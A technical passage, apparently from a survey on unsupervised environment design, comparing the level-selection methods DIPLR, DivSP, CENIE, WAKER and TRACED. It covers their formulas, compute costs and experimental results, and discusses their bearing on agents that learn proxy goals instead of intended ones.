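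KL divergence also requires an estimate of the probabilities themselves, whereas a standard solver can compute the Wasserstein distance from two sets of samples. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first.

### How DIPLR selects levels

A level's diversity score is its distance to the nearest other level in the buffer:

D(θ) = min over θ′ ≠ θ of W(μ_θ, μ_θ′)

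Using the distance to the nearest level instead of the average distance exposes near-copies. Suppose the buffer holds two pairs of levels, with a distance of 0.1 within each pair and 5 between the pairs. Each level is on average about 3.4 away from the others, which makes the buffer look varied, but only 0.1 away from its nearest level. If one member of a pair leaves the buffer, the other's score rises to 5 the next time the algorithm computes it.

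The printed algorithm follows the same loop as PLR⊥, with a replay rate of one half. Whenever it scores a level, it computes the diversity score along with the regret estimate and the staleness. The main difference is that at each iteration DIPLR replaces the stored trajectories by running the current policy on every level in the buffer. This is presumably because the distance between a trajectory from the current policy and one from a much older policy would partly measure how the agent had changed.

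DIPLR ranks the diversity scores from largest to smallest and combines this ranking with the regret ranking, using the mixing weight w. Li and colleagues also tested a diversity-only version, DIPLR⁻, which sets w to 1.

A level scores higher under this method when it differs from every other level in the buffer, so a rare kind of level has an advantage only while it is rare there. If a second level of that kind enters the buffer and the agent behaves in much the same way on both, both levels' scores drop.

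### Results in three environments

Li and colleagues compared DIPLR with domain randomization, PLR⊥, PAIRED and Minimax, which looks for levels where the agent's return is low. They left out ACCEL, whose edits they think rely on human expertise. All the test levels were new to the agents.

In Minigrid, the agent must reach a goal square within 256 steps in a maze with up to 60 wall blocks, and it sees only part of the maze at a time. In CarRacing, it drives around a track that the generator draws from 12 control points. The Formula One circuits in the test have shapes too complex for 12 points; the Singapore track would need more than 20.

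| Environment | Training per run | Test levels | DIPLR | Diversity only (DIPLR⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | 30,000 policy updates, about 250 million steps | 8 mazes designed by people | Better than PLR⊥ on all 8 | On a par with PLR⊥ or better |
| BipedalWalker | 30,000 updates, about 1 billion steps | 6 terrains | Best method on all 6 | Better than PLR⊥ on 5 of 6 |
| CarRacing | About 3,000 updates, 5.5 million steps | 3 Formula One circuits and a plain track | Better than PLR⊥ overall | Learned about as quickly as DIPLR |

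The overall comparisons use ten runs per method and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. In Minigrid, DIPLR beat PLR⊥ by more than 20% on this measure. CarRacing was a less demanding test because even domain randomization came close to the best possible performance on two of the four tracks, the plain track and the Italian circuit.

The diversity-only results are more surprising, because DIPLR⁻ ignores reward when it selects levels. It has no explicit rule against impossible levels, which filled the buffer when Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected by low return. Yet its agents did well in Minigrid, so impossible levels can't have crowded out the useful ones. This may be because an agent shut in a small space behaves much the same way in every such maze, which would give those mazes low diversity scores.

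Li and colleagues conclude that diversity helps more than regret and that the two work best together. But they measure regret by positive value loss, which is a biased estimate. Their results show that diversity can compete with this estimate for selecting levels, but not how it would compare with true regret, which an exact solver could compute in the cheese mazes.

Teoh and colleagues, whose team includes two of DIPLR's three authors, later compared DIPLR with their own novelty signal on twenty Formula One circuits. They also point out that DIPLR's score compares a level only with those currently in the buffer, so a level can count as different even if the agent has already practiced the same states and actions extensively on levels that have since been dropped.

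### What the distances cost

A buffer of N levels contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The cheese experiments use a buffer of 4,096 levels, which contains about 8.4 million pairs. The buffers that Teoh and colleagues list for their own experiments contain about 0.5 million pairs in BipedalWalker (1,000 levels), 8 million in Minigrid (4,000 levels) and 32 million in CarRacing (8,000 levels).

The number of level pairs in DIPLR grows quadratically with the number of levels, although Teoh and colleagues write that the computation grows "exponentially". Doubling the buffer roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and adding one level to a buffer of 4,096 adds 4,096 pairs. If the growth were exponential, each extra level would multiply the computation by a fixed factor, and a buffer of this size would be infeasible.

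Quadratic growth is still a problem here because each distance takes a lot of computation. Comparing two trajectories of 256 steps requires 65,536 distances between state-action pairs, and the solver then has to find the plan with the smallest total distance. An exact solver's running time grows roughly with the cube of the trajectory length. If one comparison took a millisecond, a figure chosen only for illustration, comparing all 8.4 million trajectory pairs would take about two hours and twenty minutes on a single processor.

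DIPLR may not need to compute the distance between every pair of levels each time. The printed algorithm updates only one level's scores per iteration, which requires 4,095 or 4,096 distances with a buffer of this size, or about four seconds at a millisecond each. The other levels' scores are then out of date, because the policy and its trajectories have changed. Keeping the whole ranking current would require computing the distances for all pairs.

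Collecting the trajectories may take even more computation. As printed, the algorithm runs the policy on every level in the buffer at every iteration. In Minigrid, with 4,000 levels and episodes of up to 256 steps, this takes up to 1,024,000 steps per iteration, while one policy update uses 8,192 steps in the settings that Teoh and colleagues list. A run with 30,000 updates has about 60,000 iterations, because half of the iterations only evaluate new levels, so the extra steps could add up to about 61 billion.

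The 250 million steps reported for Minigrid equal the number of updates times 8,192, so they evidently include only the experience used for training. It seems unlikely that each run also collected hundreds of times as much experience without training on it. The code probably used a shortcut, such as handling levels in large batches or refreshing the trajectories less often. In any case, the comparison with PLR⊥ holds the number of policy updates equal, not the total computation. PLR⊥ might have closed some of the gap if it had used the same extra computation for training.

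### Comparing a few representative states

*Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023), by the same three researchers with Dexun Li as lead author, introduces a diversity signal that needs less computation. Its method, DivSP, summarises each level by a small set of observed states. It uses one score to choose the states and another to compare the levels by their sets.

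The representative score measures how well a small set S stands in for O, the full set of states the agent observed on the level:

F_rep(S) = Σ over o in O of max over s in S of k(o, s)

Here k is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A set scores highly if every observed state has a close match in it. Finding the best set of a given size is computationally intractable, so DivSP takes a random sample of the observed states and builds the set greedily from it, adding whichever state raises the score most. A standard theorem guarantees that this set scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible for a set drawn from that sample.

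To compute a level's diversity score, DIPLR then finds the closest match for each of its representative states among those of all the other levels, and adds up the similarities. In an invented example with three states per level, a near-copy might have best matches of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, for a total of 2.96, while a level with an unfamiliar section might have 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, for a total of 2.34. Despite the score's name, a lower total means a more distinctive level, so DivSP ranks the levels from lowest to highest.

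Unlike DIPLR, DivSP ignores actions and how often the agent visits each state. It also lets several states share the same closest match, whereas a transport plan has to account for all the probability in both distributions. Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, so if a robot's velocity doubles, the new velocity vector has a similarity of 1 to the original. Dexun Li and colleagues state that a similarity of 1 means that two observations are identical, but this is true only if all the vectors have the same length.

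In return, the comparison takes much less computation. With ten representative states per level (again an illustrative number), comparing two levels requires computing 100 similarities, rather than computing 65,536 distances and solving a transport problem. DivSP also reruns the policy only on the level it is currently generating or replaying, not the whole buffer, so the representative states of the other levels come from older policies. The number of pairs still grows quadratically with the number of levels if the algorithm compares every level with every other.

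PAIRED estimates regret by training a second agent and comparing its return with the first agent's. DivSP avoids training a second agent by comparing the current policy, called Alice, with Bob, a copy from before the latest update. It rewards the generator for levels on which Alice does better than Bob, but this measures recent improvement more than regret. If a mouse ran to the corner before the update and still does so afterwards, it gets a return of zero both times when the cheese is elsewhere. The estimated regret is then zero, so the generator gets no reward for making such levels.

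The diversity score could partly make up for this in the buffer. DIPLR uses the combined replay probability to decide which levels to keep, while DivSP uses only the diversity score. A disambiguating level with a low regret estimate could therefore stay in the buffer if the agent observed something distinctive there. Regret still affects how often the level is replayed.

Dexun Li and colleagues tested the method in the same three environments, with five runs each, against domain randomization, Minimax, PAIRED and prioritized replay. The method did best on most of the BipedalWalker terrains and learned faster than the others. In CarRacing it matched or outperformed them on the plain track and the Italian and German circuits. In Minigrid, with at most 25 wall blocks, it only matched the best return, and domain randomization was strong there. The comparison did not include DIPLR, so it doesn't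 show how much performance is lost by using the signal that takes less compute.

A revised version, *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2025), appeared two years later. It calls the difference between Alice and Bob "marginal benefit" and treats it as an alternative to regret. It also reserves some places in the representative set for the states with the highest temporal-difference errors, on the grounds that these affect training most. As printed, the formula ranks errors by signed value, so a corner where the critic predicted a reward for cheese that wasn't there would have a large negative error and come last.

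This version outperformed domain randomization, PAIRED and REPAIRED (PAIRED with replay) in Minigrid, this time with up to 50 blocks. Dexun Li and colleagues left out PLR and ACCEL, partly because their results vary widely between runs. They also measured how varied the levels in the buffer were. Their trained generator produced the least varied buffer of the methods they compared until they added the diversity score, which made the buffer about as varied as those of methods that generate levels at random. A diversity signal may therefore help most when the generator tends to produce similar levels, although DIPLR's gains came with a random generator.

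### The same goal in training and testing

All these experiments measured how well agents did on new levels with the same goal. In Minigrid, the maze contains walls, the agent and one goal square, and the agent earns reward only by reaching that square. The BipedalWalker robot earns reward for moving forward and loses it for falling, and the car earns reward for covering new stretches of track. None of the environments has anything like the dish in the cheese mazes, so better scores are not evidence of which goal the agents learned. DIPLR can raise the rank of a disambiguating level only if an agent still pursuing the proxy behaves differently on it than on other levels, and none of these experiments measured whether agents do.

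## CENIE: choosing levels that lead to unfamiliar states and actions

Teoh and colleagues introduced Coverage-based Evaluation of Novelty In Environment (CENIE) in 2024. It compares a level with the agent's own recent experience, whereas DIPLR compares levels with one another. CENIE gives a high score to levels where the agent meets states and takes actions that have been rare lately. In three environments, agents trained on levels chosen by a mix of novelty and regret generally did better on new levels than agents trained on levels chosen by regret alone. The novelty signal also kept some levels with very low regret estimates in the buffer. It would have to do this to bring up disambiguating levels that regret estimates miss. But none of the environments had a proxy goal, so the experiments can't show whether novelty favours levels that separate two goals.

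### Comparing a level with past experience

Suppose one maze in the buffer has a long spiral corridor. DIPLR gives the maze a high score as long as no other level in the buffer has a spiral, even if the agent has already run down the corridor fifty times. Under CENIE, the maze's score falls once the agent has practised in it, because the states along the spiral are then part of the agent's recent experience.

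If the buffer holds twenty near-copies of an unfamiliar maze, DIPLR gives them all low scores, while CENIE gives them all high scores until the agent has trained on a few. CENIE's scoring could help when disambiguating levels are rare, as near-copies seem to have helped ACCEL in the cheese mazes.

Teoh and colleagues also wanted to avoid the drawbacks of two older novelty measures. POET, which evolves levels and agents together, measures how far a level's parameters are from those of its nearest neighbours, so someone has to design the parameters well for each environment. Its successor, Enhanced POET, compares how a population of agents ranks on each level. This works in any environment but requires training and evaluating many agents.

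### The novelty score

CENIE uses an estimate of how common each combination of state and action has been in the agent's experience. Counting visits would work in a small maze, but it fails in larger environments because the agent visits most states at most once, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. CENIE therefore estimates a probability density, which is high where past experience is concentrated and low where it is sparse. Similar states get similar densities even if the agent has never seen the same state twice.

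The density comes from a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell curves:

p(x) = Σₖ cₖ · N(x; mₖ, Sₖ)

Here x is a list of numbers describing one state and action. Each component k is a bell curve with centre mₖ and spread Sₖ, and the weights cₖ add up to 1. The novelty score of a level θ is the average negative log-likelihood of the T state-action pairs in the agent's trajectory:

Novelty(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ)

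For a one-dimensional example, let x be the agent's position along a corridor. Suppose the agent has spent 70% of its time around position 2 and 30% around position 8, with a standard deviation of 1 at each. The mixture then has two components, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Three invented levels, each with a three-step trajectory, score as follows.

| Level | Positions visited | Density at each position | Novelty score |
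|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.169, 0.279, 0.169 | 1.61 |
| B | 7, 8, 9 | 0.073, 0.120, 0.073 | 2.46 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 0.169, 0.038, 0.004 | 3.49 |

Level A keeps the agent where it usually is, and level B takes it somewhere it goes less often. CENIE ranks level C first because it leads into the gap between the two familiar areas, where the agent has hardly ever been.

Because the score is an average, a brief encounter with something new raises it only slightly. If ten steps of a 256-step trajectory are as unfamiliar as position 5 and the rest are as familiar as level A, the score rises from 1.61 to 1.76. The score also depends on where the current policy goes. An unfamiliar region raises a level's score only if the agent enters or at least observes it.

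Fitting the mixture begins with a clustering method called k-means++, which picks the initial centres. An algorithm called expectation-maximization then alternates between calculating how likely each component is to have produced each data point and adjusting the components to fit the points they probably produced. It stops when the parameters hardly change.

### The window, the components and the features

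CENIE fits the mixture to a sliding window of the agent's trajectories on the last 32 training levels. Teoh and colleagues limited the window because agents forget. If the agent has lost a skill it learned long ago, the levels that exercise that skill should count as novel again.

CENIE's window therefore covers only recent training. In Minigrid, the agent trains in 32 parallel copies of the environment, so if each copy plays one level per policy update, the window covers a single update. In BipedalWalker and CarRacing, with 16 copies, it covers two. CENIE ignores practice on levels that have left the window, just as DIPLR ignores practice on levels that have left the buffer. In Minigrid, the window holds 32 levels, compared with 4,000 in the buffer.

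CENIE also ranks the levels in the buffer by scores that aren't strictly comparable, because it calculated them at different times. On each replay, the version of CENIE built on PLR⊥ scores the level against the current mixture, adds the trajectory to the window and refits the mixture. The other levels keep the scores from their last visits, which CENIE calculated against older windows. If the agent trains on one of the twenty near-copies, for example, the other nineteen keep their old scores until the agent replays them.

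At each refit, CENIE tries every number of mixture components from 6 to 15 and keeps the mixture with the best silhouette score, which is high when points are close to the others in their own cluster and far from those in other clusters. Teoh and colleagues preferred this to Akaike's information criterion, a standard alternative, because that criterion penalises extra components. But a good silhouette score doesn't guarantee an accurate density in the sparse regions between clusters, where the most novel levels lie.

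The description of a state varies by environment:

- In BipedalWalker, it is the 24 numbers the robot observes, such as joint angles, ground contacts and distance readings.
- In CarRacing, the agent sees a colour image of 96 × 96 pixels, and CENIE uses the features that a convolutional network extracts from it.
- In Minigrid, the agent sees only a 5 × 5 area in front of it, so CENIE uses the hidden state of its recurrent network, which carries information from earlier steps.

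Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) argue in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that features for measuring novelty should be compact, contain all the important information and stay stable over time. They note that learned features are unstable because they change as the network learns. In Minigrid, the same maze could therefore look unfamiliar to CENIE because the network has changed since the agent last saw it. A short window limits this effect, since everything in it is recent.

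### Results in Minigrid

Teoh and colleagues combined the novelty ranking with the ranking by positive value loss, using a mixing weight w of 0.5. They call the resulting methods PLR-CENIE and ACCEL-CENIE. In Minigrid, they trained agents for 30,000 policy updates, with five runs per method, and tested them on eight mazes designed by people. PLR-CENIE did significantly better than PLR⊥ on seven mazes, and ACCEL-CENIE did better than ACCEL on all eight. Overall, PLR-CENIE matched ACCEL, although it only selects from random mazes and can't edit them.

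The largest difference came in a test maze of 51 × 51 squares, much bigger than the 15 × 15 training mazes. Episodes in the large maze last up to 5,000 steps instead of 250. PLR⊥ solved it in under 10% of episodes, while PLR-CENIE solved it in close to 50%. ACCEL solved it in about half of episodes with or without CENIE, so novelty gave ACCEL no clear benefit in this maze.

Other results suggest treating the size of this gap with caution. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on the same kind of maze, where PLR⊥ solved 19% of episodes and ACCEL 20%. It used half as many parallel environments and 20,000 updates instead of 30,000, so it is unsurprising that ACCEL scored lower than in the CENIE experiments. But PLR⊥ scored about twice as high as it did there, despite less training. The standard errors were 8 to 9 percentage points over ten runs, so five runs may not give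 a precise estimate of the gap.

Cho and colleagues also wanted to compare their method with CENIE in BipedalWalker but found no open-source implementation. They estimated CENIE's scores by applying the ratio between ACCEL and ACCEL-CENIE in the CENIE paper to their own ACCEL results, so their comparison is not an independent replication.

### Coverage and difficulty in BipedalWalker

In BipedalWalker, ACCEL-CENIE did better than ACCEL on five of the six test terrains and matched it on the sixth, which has rough ground. PLR-CENIE did better than PLR⊥ on every terrain except the one with stumps, where the two were similar. ACCEL-CENIE was the best method overall and achieved close to 55% of the best possible performance.

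To check whether the agents had experienced a wider range of states and actions, Teoh and colleagues projected the state-action pairs from training onto a plane with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together. They then divided the plane into cells and measured the share that each method had reached by the end of training.

| | Regret only | Regret and novelty |
|---|---|---|
| PLR⊥ | 43.4% | 55.3% |
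| ACCEL | 42.5% | 47.6% |

CENIE rewards levels for producing rare state-action pairs, so this mainly confirms that the signal works as intended. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because t-SNE stretches some regions and compresses others, so equal areas of the plane don't correspond to equal amounts of experience. Wider coverage also doesn't reliably go with better performance. PLR-CENIE had the widest coverage of the four methods, but ACCEL-CENIE performed better. Teoh and colleagues suggest that ACCEL makes better use of the extra variety because it starts with easy levels and gradually makes them harder.

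Teoh and colleagues graded the difficulty of each replayed level by how many thresholds it met for stump height, pit width, roughness and stair height. ACCEL mostly replayed levels that met none or one. ACCEL-CENIE replayed more levels that met two or more as training went on. Teoh and colleagues say that ACCEL's edits produce difficult levels, but selection by regret seldom picks them for training. They suspect that ACCEL keeps returning to easier levels on which regret is high but can't fall any further.

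This is similar to the problem in Keys and Chests, where the regret estimate ranked useful disambiguating levels too low. The neglected levels in BipedalWalker were physically harder, however, whereas a disambiguating level can be easy. For example, an empty maze with the cheese in the middle is very easy, but it still shows when a mouse has learned to run to the corner instead of to the cheese.

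It's also unclear how far the gains would carry over to other robots. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing training terrain on five simulated four-legged robots, and no method was among the best on every robot and every set of test levels. On one robot, the Unitree Go1, training on easy random terrain gave a success rate of 61.6% on new random levels, compared with 53.7% for ACCEL and 45.9% for PLR⊥. But on kinds of terrain that no method had trained on, ACCEL reached 45.1%, compared with 38.6% for easy random terrain. None of the fourteen methods used a novelty signal, so the benchmark doesn't show where CENIE would rank.

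### Results in CarRacing

Teoh and colleagues compared CENIE with DIPLR in detail only in the CarRacing environment. They trained agents for 2,750 updates, or about 5.5 million steps, and tested them on twenty Formula One circuits. They left out ACCEL because racing tracks are hard to edit.

| Method | Mean return over 20 circuits |
|---|---|
| Minimax | 99 |
| PAIRED | 105 |
| Domain randomization | 214 |
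| PLR⊥ (regret only) | 392 |
| Novelty only | 465 |
| DIPLR (regret and diversity) | 499 |
| PLR-CENIE (regret and novelty) | 553 |

About three fifths of PLR-CENIE's lead over DIPLR comes from the Monaco, USA and China circuits. In Monaco, PLR-CENIE scored 641, compared with 369 for DIPLR and 139 for PLR⊥. DIPLR had the higher mean on five of the twenty circuits, though by at most 31 points. Novelty may help most on circuits where the other methods do badly, but the large leads on these three circuits could also be due to chance.

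The PLR⊥ score of 392 is surprisingly low. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues reported a mean of 534 for PLR⊥ on the same twenty circuits, not far below PLR-CENIE's 553. Teoh and colleagues built on the same code, so it isn't clear why their baseline did so much worse. Comparisons within a study are fairer than comparisons across studies, but the improvement from 392 to 553 may overstate how much novelty adds to a well-tuned PLR⊥.

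### Novelty without regret

Teoh and colleagues also tested versions that select levels by novelty alone, with w set to 1.

| Environment | Novelty alone compared with PLR⊥ | Novelty alone compared with ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | Better on 6 of 8 mazes | Better on 2, worse on 4, equal on 2 |
| BipedalWalker | About equal | Worse |
| CarRacing | Better (465 and 392) | Not tested |

Novelty is thus a good substitute for regret when the levels come from a random generator, but not when ACCEL edits them. One possible reason is that ACCEL uses regret to guide its edits as well as its replay. Editing high-regret levels tends to produce more high-regret levels, whereas editing a novel level may produce an unfamiliar one that teaches the agent little. Teoh and colleagues instead attribute the difference between environments to exploration, which matters more in Minigrid because rewards there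 are much rarer than in BipedalWalker.

The BipedalWalker result also qualifies an earlier claim by the same team. *Unifying Regret and State-Action Space Coverage for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2024) used an early version of the score to choose which levels ACCEL should edit. Novelty alone and an equal mix of novelty and regret did about equally well, and both beat ACCEL by over 30% in BipedalWalker. The paper concluded that novelty matters more than regret when choosing levels to edit. In the later experiments, novelty alone did worse than regret in the same environment when used to choose which levels to replay, so the earlier conclusion holds at most for choosing levels to edit.

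### Low-regret, high-novelty levels

Two of the findings bear more directly on whether novelty can identify levels that regret estimates miss. For the first, Teoh and colleagues compared two groups of levels from PLR-CENIE's buffer in Minigrid. Levels in both groups were among the ten lowest by regret estimate, but one group was also among the ten highest by novelty and the other among the ten lowest. The high-novelty group contained complex and varied mazes, while many levels in the low-novelty group were simple and nearly empty.

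This shows that scoring levels by novelty can keep ones that regret alone would soon discard. A disambiguating level with a low regret estimate and a high novelty score would also be kept.

Minigrid has no proxy goal, and Teoh and colleagues judged the mazes by how a few examples looked, so their judgement isn't evidence that novelty gives disambiguating levels high scores. A complicated wall layout can make a maze look interesting without making the level disambiguating. If intricate walls tend to raise a level's novelty score, some disambiguating levels might even score lower than levels that favour neither goal.

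The second finding comes from CarRacing, where Teoh and colleagues added up the regret estimates of all the levels in the buffer throughout training. Although PLR-CENIE gave half the weight to novelty, its total was about the same as PLR⊥'s, or slightly higher. Their explanation is that the critic's predictions are less reliable in states the agent has rarely visited, so positive value loss, which relies on those predictions, tends to be high where novelty is high.

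This suggests that adding novelty gives up little regret, at least in CarRacing. The total doesn't show how many levels have high true regret but a low estimate, because such levels add almost nothing to it. The explanation also implies that novelty and the regret estimate partly measure the same thing. Where they agree, novelty can't correct errors in the estimate, so it would be most useful where they disagree, as they did on the low-regret mazes in Minigrid.

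### Refitting, dimensions and the mixing weight

CENIE scores levels using trajectories that PLR⊥ and ACCEL already collect, and it doesn't compare every pair of levels. Most of its extra computation comes from refitting its mixtures. As printed, the algorithm fits ten mixtures after every replay, or about 300,000 over 30,000 updates. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and suggest refitting only periodically.

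Choosing among the ten mixtures may take more computation than fitting them. An exact silhouette score requires the distance between every pair of points in the window. If each of the 32 levels contributes one 256-step rollout in Minigrid, the window holds 8,192 points and about 34 million pairs. In BipedalWalker, where a rollout lasts 2,048 steps, it would hold 65,536 points and over two billion pairs. A practical implementation could compute the score on a random sample of points instead.

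States with many features are another difficulty, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of features. In BipedalWalker, a state-action pair has 28 numbers, so fully describing one component's spread takes 406 parameters. A hypothetical hidden state of 256 numbers would need 32,896 parameters, several times the number of data points in the Minigrid window.

CENIE adds a small constant to the variances, for example 0.01 in Minigrid, to keep the fit stable. This constant can determine which levels look novel. If a feature has barely changed within the window, its variance is about 0.01, and a change of 1 in that feature adds 1/(2 × 0.01), or 50, to the score of a step. The scores in the corridor example were all below 4, so a single such feature could outweigh everything else the agent experiences on the level. Teoh and colleagues suggest compressing the states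 first. This would help only if the compression keeps the features that matter, which for goal misgeneralization include whatever distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy.

All the combined runs used a mixing weight of 0.5, and the only other values tested were 0 and 1. Since novelty alone did better than regret in some settings and worse in others, the best weight probably depends on the setting. Teoh and colleagues suggest adjusting it to the environment or changing it during training, but they didn't test either.

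### The noisy-TV problem

A level can also keep a high novelty score because it contains random detail that never becomes familiar. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues describe the noisy-TV problem, a thought experiment in which an agent that earns reward whenever it fails to predict what comes next watches a television showing static indefinitely. In their large-scale study of curiosity, they tested a version of this in a simulated maze with a television the agent could control. They found that such an agent can keep rewarding itself without making progress.

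CENIE measures density instead of prediction error, but it has the same weakness, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. The expected score of a level splits into two parts:

expected novelty = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

Here q is the distribution of state-action pairs that the agent encounters on the level, and p is the fitted mixture. The KL divergence measures how much the level differs from past experience, and it shrinks to zero as the mixture approaches q. The entropy H(q) measures how spread out the level's own states and actions are, and it remains however much the agent practices. A feature that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 has an average score of at least 1.42, even when it is completely familiar. If the standard deviation is 10, the minimum is 3.72, which is higher than the score of level C in the corridor example, where the agent was somewhere new.

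*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the same split for prediction errors and mentions subtracting the entropy as a remedy. For CENIE, this would mean estimating the entropy of each level from the agent's trajectory, which is difficult when states have many features. Another option is the pseudo-count, which measures how much a visit changes the estimated density. One more frame of static hardly changes a model already fitted to thousands, so it would receive a low score. Teoh and colleagues cite pseudo-counts as an inspiration, but their score uses the density directly.

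*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. An early solution was to reward falling prediction errors instead of high ones. Later methods ignored anything the agent couldn't influence, but they failed when the agent could control the TV. Random network distillation trains one network to reproduce the output of another, fixed network on the current observation, instead of predicting the future, so the correct answer is never random. But in experiments from *Beyond Surprise* (2023), where an agent in a 3D maze could switch to a screen of white noise at any time, random network distillation still gave its highest rewards for watching the noise.

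In level selection, the equivalent of the television would be a level with flickering lights or randomly moving scenery. With w at 0.5, half of the replay probability depends on the regret ranking, so noisy levels couldn't take over training completely. But they could take up most of the half that depends on novelty, especially at the sharp temperatures common in these experiments. CENIE would then replay a disambiguating level with a low regret estimate hardly more often than selection by regret alone would. The mazes, terrains and race tracks that Teoh and colleagues used have little randomness of this kind, so their results don't show how well CENIE handles it.

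## WAKER and TRACED: scoring levels by the errors of a learned world model

A world model is a network that learns to predict the next state of an environment from the current state and the agent's action. If the model predicts poorly on a level, the agent probably still has something to learn there. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduced WAKER, which collects data without reward and favours the levels where the model seems to err most. TRACED (Cho and colleagues, 2025) adds prediction error to an ordinary regret estimate.

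Both methods improved performance on new levels, but nobody seems to have tested either with a proxy goal. WAKER's model has to work for every possible reward function, so in theory it should cover states that matter only under the intended goal. But prediction error measures how well the model predicts what happens next, not what earns reward, so a level can be perfectly predictable and still distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

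### A world model for every reward function

WAKER's world model has two parts. An encoder compresses what the agent has observed so far into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state. A policy can then train on imagined trajectories inside the model instead of in the real environment.

Training has two stages. In the first, an exploration policy collects data and the world model learns from it, with no reward function. In the second, someone supplies a reward function and a new policy learns to maximise it inside the model, without collecting more data. Since the first stage has to prepare for any task, Rigter and colleagues look for the world model M that solves

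min over M of max over θ and R of G_R(π̂; θ)

Here π̂ is the policy that is optimal inside the model for level θ and reward function R, and G_R is its regret on the real level. Ordinary minimax regret takes the worst case over levels for one known reward function, while this version takes it over reward functions as well.

Nobody can compute this directly, so Rigter and colleagues derive an upper bound from the model's errors. Suppose the best route to some goal has a true return of 0.99, but the model predicts 0.90. Another route has a true return of 0.80, but the model predicts 0.93. The policy trained in the model takes the second route, for a regret of 0.19. The regret can't exceed the sum of the two errors, 0.09 + 0.13 = 0.22, because the second route's predicted return is at least as high as the first's.

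In general, each of these errors is at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the average prediction error along the route. The routes depend on the reward function, which is unknown in the first stage. The proof therefore replaces both with the route of an exploration policy that seeks out the largest errors:

G_R(π̂; θ) ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² · E(θ) for every R

E(θ) is the model's average prediction error on level θ under that exploration policy, measured by total variation distance. In an environment without randomness, where the model predicts a single next state, E(θ) is the share of steps the model predicts wrongly. Reducing the largest E(θ) over all levels therefore lowers the upper bound on regret for every later task.

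The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is uninformative unless E(θ) is below about 0.0025, or one wrong prediction in 400 steps. It also assumes that the encoder keeps everything relevant to reward and that training in the model finds the optimal policy. It gives a reason to reduce the largest errors, but not a practical guarantee about a trained agent.

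### How WAKER chooses levels

The true error is also unknown, so WAKER estimates it as the variance in the next latent state predicted by an ensemble of ten networks. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), the source of WAKER's exploration policy, explains why this works. The networks start from different initial values and are trained on the data in different orders, so their predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs and converge after training on those inputs. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) had already used the same variance to reward an agent for exploring, and WAKER also uses it to choose levels.

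The procedure repeats these steps:

1. With probability 0.2, draw a random level. Otherwise, choose a level from those already visited, favouring high error estimates.
2. Run the exploration policy on the level and add the trajectory to the stored data.
3. Train the world model on the stored data.
4. Start imagined trajectories from stored ones, measure the ensemble's disagreement along them and update the error estimates of the levels they came from.

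The last step lets WAKER update a level's score without running the agent there again, whereas prioritized replay keeps the old score until the agent's next visit.

WAKER has two versions. WAKER-M scores levels by the size of the estimated error, and WAKER-R scores them by how fast that error is falling. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) applies a similar idea to WAKER-R's in exploration, rewarding an agent for improvement in the model's predictions over all the transitions the agent has visited. A score based on improvement should ignore errors that never shrink, such as those in the noisy-TV problem. Ensemble disagreement already helps with these errors, since networks that can't predict a random outcome can still agree on its average.

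WAKER-M standardises each estimate by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives z. It chooses a level with probability proportional to exp(z/η), where η is a temperature set to 1. A level two standard deviations above the mean is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one at the mean. This is a much weaker preference for high-scoring levels than in the cheese mazes, where the top-ranked level received nearly all of the score-based replay probability.

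### Experiments with robots and coloured blocks

Rigter and colleagues tested WAKER in four image-based environments. In Terrain Walker and Terrain Hopper, a simulated robot moves over uneven ground. In Clean Up and Car Clean Up, a robot pushes green and blue blocks into coloured goal areas. They trained each world model without reward, then used it to train policies for several tasks, 14 in total. They tested these policies on 100 random levels and averaged the ten worst results, because true regret was unavailable.

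| Task | Random levels | WAKER-M | WAKER-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: sort blocks by colour | 0.397 | 0.711 | 0.643 |
| Car Clean Up: sort blocks by colour | 0.665 | 0.894 | 0.815 |
| Terrain Walker: walk | 749 | 818 | 805 |
| Terrain Hopper: hop | 279 | 342 | 301 |
| Terrain Hopper: stand | 662 | 640 | 699 |

The block scores are the share of blocks in the right area, and the robot scores are returns. All scores are means of five runs. WAKER-M beat random selection on 13 of the 14 tasks, and the gain was mostly on the hardest levels. Over all 100 levels, the sorting score in Clean Up rose only from 0.929 to 0.973. WAKER also reduced the model's worst errors in predicting images, which supports the idea that better predictions led to better policies.

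WAKER-M also outperformed random selection outside the training range. On levels with one more block than any training level, its average score over the three Clean Up tasks was 0.530, compared with 0.329 for random selection. Choosing difficult levels by hand was less reliable. Training only on the most complex Clean Up level gave a sorting score of 0.240 on the worst levels, well below random selection.

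WAKER depends heavily on its exploration policy. When the robot explored at random, the worst-case sorting score in Clean Up was close to zero whether or not WAKER chose the levels. Rigter and colleagues call this dependence a limitation for more complex environments.

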